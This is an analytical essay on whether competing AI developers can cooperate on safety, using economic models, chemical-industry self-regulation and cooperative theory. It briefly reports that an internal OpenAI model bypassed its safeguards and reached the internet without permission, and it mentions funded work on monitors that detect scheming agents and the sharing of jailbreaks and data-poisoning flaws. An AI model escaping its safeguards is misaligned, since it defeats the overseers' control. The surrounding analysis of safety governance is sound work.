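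The assumption that each developer makes one all-or-nothing choice also matters. Real developers deal with one another for years, and a company that shirks this year may find its rivals less helpful next year. Elinor Ostrom showed that communities sharing a fishery or a forest often manage to protect it by themselves. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) summarises her conditions: the users must be able to negotiate common rules, observe whether others keep them and enforce them. Frontier developers are few enough to negotiate. Observing is harder because rivals cannot see an unreleased model the way fishers can see a boat from the shore.

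Finally, AI developers don't quite fit the example, where everyone gains equally and nobody can keep an outsider from benefiting. Both differences affect what follows.

### The AI Safety Fund

Money is the easiest thing for developers to pool. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund dates from October 2023 and has a little over $10 million. The Forum's four founding companies contributed, as did philanthropic donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations.

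The Fund has made two rounds of grants to independent researchers, the first in April 2024. The non-profit Meridian Institute ran the Fund until 2025, when it announced that it was closing and the Frontier Model Forum took over. In December 2025 the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named eleven recipients of more than $5 million. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Other grants funded research on biological threats, cyberattacks and groups of AI agents that work together.

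The Fund chose the eleven from over 100 proposals submitted in response to requests it had issued about a year earlier. Some of the rejected proposals may have been poor, but the number submitted suggests that the Fund could have used more money. The remaining money will go to narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

This may be free-riding, although the sums are small. If the four companies had split the first $10 million equally, each would have paid $2.5 million, which Google or Microsoft would hardly notice. Outside donors covered part of the $10 million, even though the companies stand to benefit commercially from better tests. This is what we would expect from the five-developer example.

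A developer may also give little to a common fund, even if it spends generously on safety, because it prefers to hire its own researchers, direct their work and use the results first. A small fund therefore doesn't show that developers spend little on safety. Whether they share that spending matters most for work that no single developer would do for itself, such as an evaluation method that everyone, including governments, can trust.

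### Why warnings are harder to pool than money

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange information about threats. It covers three things, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026:

- flaws in models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into models or manipulate them, and information about who may be behind these attempts;
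- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously in dangerous ways.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes the agreement as narrowly scoped to risks to national security and public safety, which leaves out many other AI risks.

The Forum reports that members have exchanged all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It has also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It is encouraging that direct competitors are giving one another lists of working jailbreaks, not just promising to cooperate. However, the Forum gives no example of a member that fixed a flaw because of a warning.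 It also gives no count of the warnings or breakdown by company, so a reader cannot tell whether six companies share freely or two supply most of the warnings.

It is easy to check whether a member has paid $2 million into a fund, but nobody outside a company knows how many incidents it has decided not to mention. Giving a warning takes staff time, and the company may also reveal how a safeguard works, admit to a failure that could come up in a lawsuit, or show competitors what an unreleased model can do. If a member feels cheated, it can stop its next payment but not take back a warning that its rivals have already read.

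The arithmetic also changes when developers share reports of flaws instead of pooling money. Suppose each of the five developers discovers one serious flaw a year. Knowing about a flaw is worth 0.4 to a developer, and the effort, embarrassment and legal risk of reporting one to the others amount to a loss of 1. (These numbers are again invented.) A developer gains nothing from its own report, because it already knows about the flaw. If all five report honestly, each receives four warnings worth 1.6 in total and comes out 0.6 ahead, compared with 1 ahead under pooled money. If only three report, each of them receives two warnings worth 0.8 in total and ends up 0.2 behind, so three developers are no longer enough for cooperation to benefit its members.

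Members can keep warnings among themselves, which they cannot do with published research. An outsider then gets nothing, so all five developers have a reason to join. Olson's term for a benefit that goes only to those who take part is a selective incentive. Such an incentive draws companies in but does not make them honest, because a member that hides its own flaw and reads the other four warnings gains 1.6 instead of 0.6.

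The Forum plans to try exchanging information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. This would give outsiders less reason to join, but it is probably still right. A jailbreak that works on an outsider's model can hurt the public just as badly, and an outsider that receives warnings may have some of its own to share.

Developers might make reporting compulsory, but in a May 2026 issue brief the Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing information exchange with incident reporting, which involves formal notification. Voluntary exchanges can be informal and continuous, and can include early suspicions. The Forum argues that combining the two could produce a scheme too broad to act on or too narrow for meaningful oversight. This is a fair point about design, since engineers will share fewer early suspicions if each one becomes an official record. Keeping the two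 separate also suits the Forum's members, who would still choose what to share. A duty to report serious incidents to someone outside the companies would address hidden flaws in a way that a voluntary exchange among developers cannot.

### A pause that depends on competitors

A developer gives up less by making grants and issuing warnings than by holding back a model. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

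In the five-developer example, a unit of safety work always costs 1, but how much a developer loses by pausing depends on what everyone else does. If rivals carry on, the developer that pauses loses customers and staff to them, and the public gains less because a rival may release an equally dangerous model a few weeks later. The old pledge committed Anthropic to accept those losses alone if necessary, like the single contributor who loses 0.6.

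It would be a little unfair to call the change free-riding, because Anthropic was declining to make a sacrifice whose benefit its competitors could cancel, not planning to benefit from their restraint. But the new condition depends on Anthropic's lead, not on whether its rivals would also pause. If every developer adopted the same rule, only a company well ahead would pause, and in a close race nobody would. A promise to pause if two named rivals also paused would work more like the coalition of three, provided that each could check that the others had stopped.

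### Responsible Care

Evidence from AI is limited because these bodies are young and publish little about what individual members do. The chemical industry has a much longer record. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main American trade association, then the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care.

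According to King and Lenox, every member of the association had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but did not set specific results. For instance, a company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose its own target and could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

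The association relied on embarrassment, shared values and the exchange of good ideas. To see whether these were enough, King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, which owned 3,606 plants, from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. About 130 of the firms took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

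Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of the programme. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after 1990 than before because non-members sped up, while members improved no faster than they had before the programme.

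When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They also caution that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier than non-members. The safer conclusion is that King and Lenox found no sign that the programme helped.

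A comparison like this is also weak because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution are the ones that sign up, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking at the other plants that a firm owned. In an earlier draft, they explain the idea with Dow Chemical. If local pressure on a plant in New Jersey makes Dow more likely to join, then Dow's plant in Louisiana is also more likely to belong to a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Pollution at the Louisiana plant is then a fairer test of what membership does.

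They studied 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of the usual decline. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, because their draft, which covered fewer plants, showed increases of only 7–9%, and only in some versions of the analysis. They did not find in either the draft or the final paper that membership reduced pollution on average.

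Perhaps companies did worse after joining because membership reduced the pressure on them. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency than other chemical companies. A company could thus benefit from membership whatever it did about its emissions.

Despite its weak enforcement, the programme seems to have reduced accidents, though not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. With another statistical method they estimated 0.66, which would still have avoided about $180 million a year in losses.

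The most likely reason is that other people would suffer most of the harm. A company that learns how to prevent explosions keeps much of the benefit, because an explosion wrecks its own plant and injures its own staff. It gains less from cutting emissions, which mostly harm the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, a shared safety body should do better at preventing theft of its members' models than at preventing harm to people who have never used them.

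### What happened when outsiders began to check

The association decided in 2002 to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audit by the end of 2007. There had been good reason to doubt what companies said about themselves. In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. In a 2014 draft on accidents, Li, Khanna and Vidovic report that 58% responded and only 17% of those answered all nine.

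Andrew King thought the industry had learned from its critics. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he credits it with changing the programme's leadership, bringing in outside verification and designing a way to discipline companies that didn't comply. He saw signs of improvement, but the research he cites was published in 2005, just as certification was becoming compulsory.

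Later results were disappointing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared how members' and non-members' emissions changed after 2005. It detected no effect of certification on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect either.

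Part of the explanation may be what the auditors certified. They checked that a company had a management system and could show progress, but the programme still set no limit on emissions. In a 2013 draft of their paper, Vidovic and colleagues had expected certification to improve members' performance. The association introduced it in a 2002 overhaul, after recognising that government rules had come to cover most of the programme's original activities (75% by 2002, up from 13% in 1988). The draft also cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants did cut pollution more than others. Outside checks can evidently help, but they are not enough if the standard requires very little.

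The signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors. But if each company decides for itself what its controls must achieve, it could pass every audit and still run a serious risk, much as a chemical company could keep its certificate without meeting any particular limit on pollution.

### When it pays to contribute anyway

Olson expected a company with enough at stake to pay even if nobody else did. Suppose one of the five developers is much larger than the rest and gains 1.1 from a unit of safety work that costs 1, while the others still gain 0.4. The large developer will provide the unit alone, because it still gains 0.1 after paying the full cost. King and Lenox think DuPont was in this position in the chemical industry. They found that companies were more likely to join Responsible Care if they were larger, were better known or made little besides chemicals.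 The founders of the Frontier Model Forum also fit this pattern, since they include two of the world's largest technology companies.

Shared reputation is another reason to pay. In earlier research cited by Barnett and King, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% when one drug company recalled a product, and General Motors lost more than Ford or Chrysler when either of them recalled cars. A developer may reasonably fear that a disaster with a rival's model would bring public anger and hasty laws on the whole industry. Nuclear operators have an even stronger reason to watch one another because they share liability as well as a reputation.

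A company that pays to protect its industry's reputation may not be paying for greater safety. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care existed, which suggests that the programme protected the industry. Over much of the same period, other researchers could find no benefit for the people breathing the emissions. King and Lenox offered an explanation: a shared reputation, unlike a shared fish stock, depends on what people believe, so a trade association can protect it by changing those beliefs without making its members any safer.

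A large developer also stops paying early. Suppose a second unit of safety work costs 1 and is worth 0.9 to the large developer and 0.4 to each of the other four. The work is worth 2.5 to the five together, but the large developer still won't pay for it because its own benefit is less than the cost.

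## Why do members underinvest in work that pays off late?

A developer may refuse to pay for safety work even when it would gain more than it spent, because the gain comes too late. A test facility might need many years to pay for itself, and some of the companies asked to fund it may expect to be gone by then. The same horizon problem leads a retiring dairy farmer to vote against a brand campaign. This problem is separate from free-riding, because a member with a short horizon would vote against paying its share even if every other member had already paid.

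### A facility that lasts ten years

Suppose a shared safety body wants to build a secure facility for testing models. One member's share of the cost is $100 million, due now. The facility would save that member $20 million a year for ten years, because it would no longer have to pay for tests elsewhere. (These figures, like all those in the worked examples below, are invented.)

Money that arrives later is worth less today, since the member could invest today's money in something else. At a discount rate of 10%, $20 million a year from now is worth 20/1.1, or $18.2 million, and $20 million in two years is worth 20/1.1<sup>2</sup>, or $16.5 million. Adding up all ten years, in millions of dollars, gives

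20/1.1 + 20/1.1<sup>2</sup> + … + 20/1.1<sup>10</sup> = 122.9

The share is therefore worth 22.9 more than it costs. For a member that expects to benefit for only four years, only the first four terms count. They total 63.4, so the member would lose 36.6 by paying.

| Years the member expects to benefit | Value today | Gain or loss after paying 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.4 | −36.6 |
| 6 | 87.1 | −12.9 |
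| 7 | 97.4 | −2.6 |
| 8 | 106.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 122.9 | 22.9 |

The facility is worth paying for only if a member expects it to save money for at least eight years. If three of five members expect fewer years of savings, they can outvote the other two.

Few members know in advance when they will leave, but a small risk of leaving has a similar effect. Suppose a member has a 5% chance each year of leaving before it collects that year's savings. It has a 60% chance of staying for the whole decade, but its share is now worth only 97.4 on average, slightly less than it costs.

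Now suppose the member can sell its share when it leaves. After four years, the buyer can expect six more years of savings, worth 87.1 at that point. Discounted over the four years before the sale, this comes to 87.1/1.1<sup>4</sup>, or 59.5, which is the amount missing: 63.4 + 59.5 = 122.9. A member that plans to leave early now values the facility as highly as one that plans to stay.

This works only if the price is fair. If the buyer pays half of what the remaining years are worth, the departing member ends up with a total of 93.1 and votes no again. A low price is quite likely because only a handful of frontier developers could use the facility, and this is one of the difficulties with transferable membership rights.

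A developer that votes against a ten-year programme may be short-sighted, or it may reasonably expect the results to go out of date quickly. If new models made the facility useless after four years, it would be worth 63.4 to everybody, and the members would be right not to build it. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, tests written for today's models may not stay useful for long.

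### Do cooperatives underinvest in practice?

Economists who study farm cooperatives have developed this argument more than they have tested it. In *Property Rights and the Investment Behavior of U.S. Agricultural Cooperatives*, Condon (1990) added members' limited rights to a standard model of how firms invest. The model yielded four possible reasons for cooperatives to invest less than investor-owned firms, including the horizon problem. Condon presented these as hypotheses about what would restrain investment "if active", and left it to later case studies and statistical work to find out whether they were.

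Peterson (1992), in *The Economic Role and Limitations of Cooperatives*, treated membership itself as an investment. A farmer gets a share X of the cooperative's earnings, A, and may also earn more on her own farm by dealing with the cooperative (F<sub>c</sub>) than by dealing with another firm (F<sub>n</sub>). If these amounts arrive every year for ever and r is the discount rate, she should join when

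(X × A + F<sub>c</sub> − F<sub>n</sub>) / r > X × V

where V is the total value of the members' investment, so that the right-hand side is what she has to put in. For members of a non-profit safety body, X × A is zero, so their whole return comes through their own businesses, as in the test facility example, and stops when they leave the business.

The words "for ever" matter because a saving of 20 a year that never ends is worth 200 at a 10% discount rate, and a member who never leaves has no horizon problem. Peterson admits the assumption of permanence is unrealistic but maintains that dropping it changes the results only in degree.

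Other economists, including Fahlbeck and Olesen in papers published in 2007, doubt that the horizon problem matters much. A farmer who expects her daughter to take over the farm may care about returns long after her own retirement. Cooperatives can also borrow. If the safety body in the example borrowed the member's $100 million at 10% and repaid it over ten years, the member would owe $16.3 million a year and save $20 million, leaving it $3.7 million ahead in every year that it belonged, however soon it left. This works only if somebody takes over a departing member's payments. A cautious lender might require the original members to guarantee the loan, which would make leaving early expensive again.

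The growth of American marketing cooperatives also fits poorly with the idea that cooperatives persistently underinvest. By Condon's own figures, their market share rose from 20% in 1951 to nearly 33% in 1981, and in dairy, which needs expensive plants, from 45% to over 71%. These are shares of sales, which a cooperative can increase by merging or signing up more farmers, so they do not measure investment directly. They are also weak evidence about research, where Royer expected the horizon problem to be worst. Since a shared safety body would spend most of its money on research and testing, the growth of dairy cooperatives is only mildly reassuring.

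### Cooperation that depends on the future

A short horizon can also damage cooperation by weakening what game theorists call the shadow of the future, the influence that expected later dealings have on how the parties behave now. This effect does not depend on long-lived assets.

Suppose two developers agree not to release any model until a shared evaluation body has tested it. In each period, say half a year, each can keep the agreement or break it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of 6 for that period. A developer that breaks it while the other keeps it gets 10 for that period, because it reaches the market first. The other then stops cooperating for good, and each gets 2 in every later period.

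Let δ (delta) be the discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The two choices are worth:

- Keep the agreement: 6 + 6δ + 6δ<sup>2</sup> + … = 6/(1 − δ)
- Break it now: 10 + 2δ + 2δ<sup>2</sup> + … = 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when 6 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 2δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later period, so it will keep the agreement if it gives the future enough weight. When δ is 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 60 and breaking it is worth 28.

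Now suppose there is a 50% chance each period that the game ends, perhaps because a government takes over testing or one company buys the other. A payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now if the game continues and nothing if it doesn't, so the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Keeping the agreement is now worth 10.9 and breaking it 11.6, so a company does better by breaking it, even though the companies are as patient as before and the rules are the same.

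Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If the other developer takes two periods to notice a breach, the cheat collects 10 twice, and cooperation needs δ<sup>2</sup> ≥ 0.5, or a discount factor of at least about 0.71. With δ at 0.9 and no risk that the game ends, the agreement can survive a delay of six periods but not seven.

The calculation shows only that cooperation can last. If each developer expects the other to break the agreement, each does best to break it too, and that outcome is equally stable.

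The facility and the agreement fail for different reasons. A member can trust all the others completely and still reject the facility because it will leave before the later savings arrive. In the agreement, which is a repeated game, a developer may cheat even if it is sure of staying in business for decades, because it expects this particular relationship to end. Paying a departing member a fair price for its share solves the first problem. It helps with the second only to the extent that a buyer would pay less for a place in an agreement that has collapsed.

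### Losing the lead and leaving the industry

A frontier developer is much more likely to lose the lead than to disappear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, today's leader can't count on still being ahead next year.

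A developer that has slipped to third place will still have models to test. It will probably soon train models with the abilities that the leader's models already have, so it will need the same tests a few months later. OpenAI spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in the market for coding and productivity tools, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). It still ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion and was considering a stock-market listing. Counting each change of leader as an exit would therefore greatly exaggerate the horizon problem.

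If the lead changes often, an agreement could even become more stable, because a leader that expects to be behind in a year has some reason to want rules that hold leaders back. But a safety body that admits only companies at the frontier might expel a member whose models have fallen behind. That member would then lose the benefits it had helped to pay for, as the retiring dairy farmer does.

Members may underinvest in work that pays off late if they believe that one developer may soon gain an irreversible lead. The usual reason for this belief is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human help. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to in the near future. If it can, a lead of a few months could become permanent.

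In the repeated game, this belief raises the chance that the game will end and makes cheating more attractive. In the earlier case, with δ at 0.9 and no risk of the game ending, suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that breaking the agreement would put it so far ahead that its rival could never punish it. With that lead, it would get 10 in every later period instead of 2. Breaking the agreement is now worth 10 + 9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) = 64, against 60 for keeping it. The developer need not be short-sighted to cheat, because the more it cares about the distant future, the more it values a permanent lead.

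### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81 billion. People often expect a listing to make a company more short-sighted, because its managers then have to explain each quarter's results to investors.

A share is a saleable claim on all of a company's future earnings, so an investor who plans to sell in a year still cares about earnings in 2036 if the next buyer will pay for them. A farmer in a traditional cooperative has no comparable claim to sell. In principle, then, a listed developer should value long-term safety work more accurately than a company whose owners cannot sell their stakes.

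This depends on investors being able to see what the work is worth. Most of them know very little about a confidential test programme shared with competitors, but they can see a missed revenue target immediately. Being listed also doesn't let a developer sell its place in a safety body. Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares, but if Anthropic left a shared test facility, both they and the company would lose the facility's remaining value.

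OpenAI is in a more difficult position because it may go public next year and its revenue is nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. A company that wants to impress investors within months has a reason to delay spending on anything they can't see.

### The delays described on 30 November 2026

Both companies say they have recently given up some progress for safety. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if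 safety had not improved enough by January.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause is partial, and Anthropic released updates to its most capable lines of models, Mythos and Fable, on 9 November. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable.

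OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay a few hours later. They recalled that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that the pause followed an incident in which an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

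Neither company quantified what it lost by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said that holding back releases had led to "costly delays". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His clearest example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back for four months, as Constantin (2026) reported in October in *I take responsibility*. Amodei thought this delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. OpenAI said only that its pause had hurt its competitive position.

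The training delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Smaller experiments are continuing there and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The same article reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are due to follow. Those transfers may matter more than the delay if they last beyond January.

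Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see when pretraining starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The one good piece of evidence on Anthropic's side is that it had already told investors of a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic did postpone something.

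There is no clear evidence that investors saw the delay as expensive. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. But MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to Amodei's essay. OpenAI's disappointing revenue is equally poor evidence of what its pause cost, because people familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of its newest model, GPT-6.2.

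### Do the delays count against short-sightedness?

These two cases count against a crude version of the prediction, in which a developer never gives up present gains for later safety. Anthropic's delay is the better counterexample because it did not follow an incident. It is also notable because the company had dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and chose the delay shortly before it sold shares to the public.

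The delays are weak evidence about the horizon problem, which predicts something narrower. Each company decided alone, about its own models, and will soon get much of the benefit itself. Better security protects an asset that cost Anthropic a great deal to build, and OpenAI was dealing with a model that had already escaped its controls. Paying $100 million for a shared facility is different because the later savings may go to whoever replaces you.

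The two companies may also have lost less ground by slowing down at the same time. If both lose several weeks in the same autumn, neither falls far behind the other, though Google and the Chinese developers may gain on both. OpenAI evidently worries about rivals gaining ground, because it wants common standards that would keep careful companies from losing out to faster ones. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. A company that asks for a law binding both itself and its rivals may be far-sighted but still unwilling to bear a long delay alone.

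People disagree about how much patience safety requires. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, since the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right, a developer's willingness to lose six weeks is very weak evidence that it would do what is needed.

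The AI Safety Fund is closer to the case the theory describes, because several developers pay into it and outsiders do the work. Its plan to concentrate on urgent, narrow projects is consistent with members having short horizons, but it may also be a sensible choice for such a small fund.

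## Can developers with different businesses agree on one programme?

Developers that pay their dues and expect to stay for decades still have to decide what to spend the money on. A company that rents out computing power may want tests for cyberattacks. A company that lets anyone download its models may worry more about what people do with them afterwards. Because they share one budget, each pays for some work it would not have chosen.

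### The original problem concerns risk

Economists first used the term "portfolio problem" more narrowly, to describe how members who cannot sell part of a risky stake press their cooperative to invest more cautiously.

Suppose a dairy farmer earns $100,000 in a good year and $40,000 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. (All figures in these examples are invented.) Her cooperative can either expand its cheese plant, which would pay her $30,000 in a good year and nothing in a bad one, or build a warehouse, which would pay her $10,000 every year.

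| Her income, in thousands of dollars | Good year | Bad year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm and warehouse | 110 | 50 | 80 |
| Farm and plant expansion | 130 | 40 | 85 |
| Farm, with her claim on the expansion sold for 13 a year | 113 | 53 | 83 |

If the farmer needs $50,000 a year to keep her farm, she votes for the warehouse, even though the expansion pays more on average. An investor with many other holdings might pay her $13,000 a year for a claim that averages $15,000. She would then be better off than with the warehouse in both good years and bad, and would vote for the expansion. The ban on selling prevents this trade, so the cooperative loses the better project.

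Franken and Cook (2015), in *Investment Constraints in Agricultural Cooperatives*, looked for this problem in about 1,170 survey responses from members of three cooperatives. Most of the responses came from members of Fonterra, which handled about 95% of New Zealand's milk. The survey asked whether members wanted their cooperative to invest in processing technology, which usually serves a single commodity. Each additional commodity a farmer produced made support about 3 percentage points less likely, as the theory predicts.

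Farmers who planned to expand were 7 points more likely to support the investment. Franken and Cook count this as evidence of a further portfolio problem, over how far a cooperative should move from farming into processing. But they had offered arguments for an effect in either direction, so this was a weak test. Their model predicted 57% of the answers correctly, while always guessing "yes" would have been right 51% of the time. Only 8.2% of Fonterra's members replied to the survey. Farmers' circumstances seem to affect what they want from a cooperative, but the survey leaves most of their disagreement unexplained.

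A non-profit safety body pays its members no returns, so a developer has no risky income from it to sell. Its members still have to fund a fixed mix of programmes, though. A developer that wants more cyber testing can do some in-house, but it cannot withdraw its share of the money from a biology programme it considers useless unless it leaves the body.

### How a majority rejects a good project

Suppose five members vote on an upgrade to their shared testing. It costs $50 million, which they would split equally.

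| Member | Value of the upgrade | Share of the cost | Gain or loss | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | −8 | No |
| B | 4 | 10 | −6 | No |
| C | 9 | 10 | −1 | No |
| D | 30 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
| E | 40 | 10 | 30 | Yes |
| Total | 85 | 50 | 35 | Rejected, 3–2 |

All three opponents vote sensibly, but together the five members lose $35 million. Votes don't measure how much each member values the upgrade, so the result depends on C, the median member, who values it at $9 million, less than the $10 million share. The average member values it at $17 million.

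Unlike interests don't always have this effect:

| Values to the five members | Total value | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9, 30, 40 | 85 | 9 | Rejected, 3–2 |
| 1, 9, 17, 25, 33 | 85 | 17 | Accepted, 3–2 |
| 11, 12, 15, 20, 27 | 85 | 15 | Accepted, 5–0 |
| 11, 11, 11, 0, 0 | 33 | 11 | Accepted, 3–2 |

With values of 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, the members still disagree a great deal, but they reach the right decision because the median equals the average. When a few members value an upgrade far more than the rest, the vote can reject it even though it is worth more than it costs. The vote can also approve an upgrade that is worth less than it costs. In the last row, three members approve one that costs 50 and is worth 33, because the other two pay 20 of the bill.

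D and E could still get the upgrade despite the first vote. They could pay the other three 15 to cover their losses and still gain 35 between them. They could pay C alone slightly more than 1 for its vote, leaving A and B with their losses. Or they could fund the upgrade themselves at 25 each, gaining 5 and 15 respectively, and let the others use it for free.

These bargains are hard to reach because only the member itself knows what an upgrade is worth to it. C has an incentive to claim a loss of 5, and E to claim a value of 26. If D and E often pay for everybody, a member that values the next upgrade at 12 may vote no and hope to get it free.

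### Member ownership or an outside owner

Would the five do better if an outsider owned the testing body? Hart and Moore (1998), in *Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership*, compared a non-profit cooperative with one vote per member to a firm whose outside owner makes all the decisions and keeps the profit. They assumed that private information prevents people from bargaining their way out of a bad decision.

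Research comparing cooperatives with outside ownership found that a cooperative reaches the best outcome when its members rank the options in the same order, even if some care more than others. For example, if five members value an upgrade at 11, 12, 15, 20 and 27, they all prefer to have it and vote for it unanimously. An outside owner typically does worse because she considers the customer closest to leaving rather than the average customer.

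Suppose each of the five pays an outside owner a fee of 20 and would leave if the service became any worse value for money. If she builds the upgrade and wants to keep A, she can raise the fee by only 2, which brings in 10 against a cost of 50. Raising it by 30 would drive away A, B and C. She does better to build nothing, which is also what the majority would choose. If the upgrade were worth 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 to the members, she would still build nothing, although they would have voted for it.

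She would do better than under the vote if she could sell the upgrade separately. At a price of 30, D and E would buy it, and she would make a profit of 10. A, B and C would go without it, though including them would cost nothing extra, so the total gain would be 20 instead of the possible 35.

Hart and Moore found that under perfect competition an outside owner makes the best decisions, since customers who dislike what she offers can go elsewhere. A cooperative typically doesn't make the best decisions, because it can use any cost advantage over its rivals to shelter its members from competition, and the median voter may still be unrepresentative. Hart and Moore's earlier paper, *The Governance of Exchanges* (1996), concludes more generally that cooperatives become less efficient relative to outside ownership as competition increases and as members' interests become more skewed.

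Pirrong (1999), in *A Theory of Financial Exchange Organization*, objected that Hart and Moore's model looks only at voting and leaves out bargains between members. The model therefore cannot explain why exchanges have elaborate committees and procedures, which exist partly to support such bargains. It also predicts for-profit exchanges under conditions that Hart and Moore thought likely, whereas most exchanges had been non-profits.

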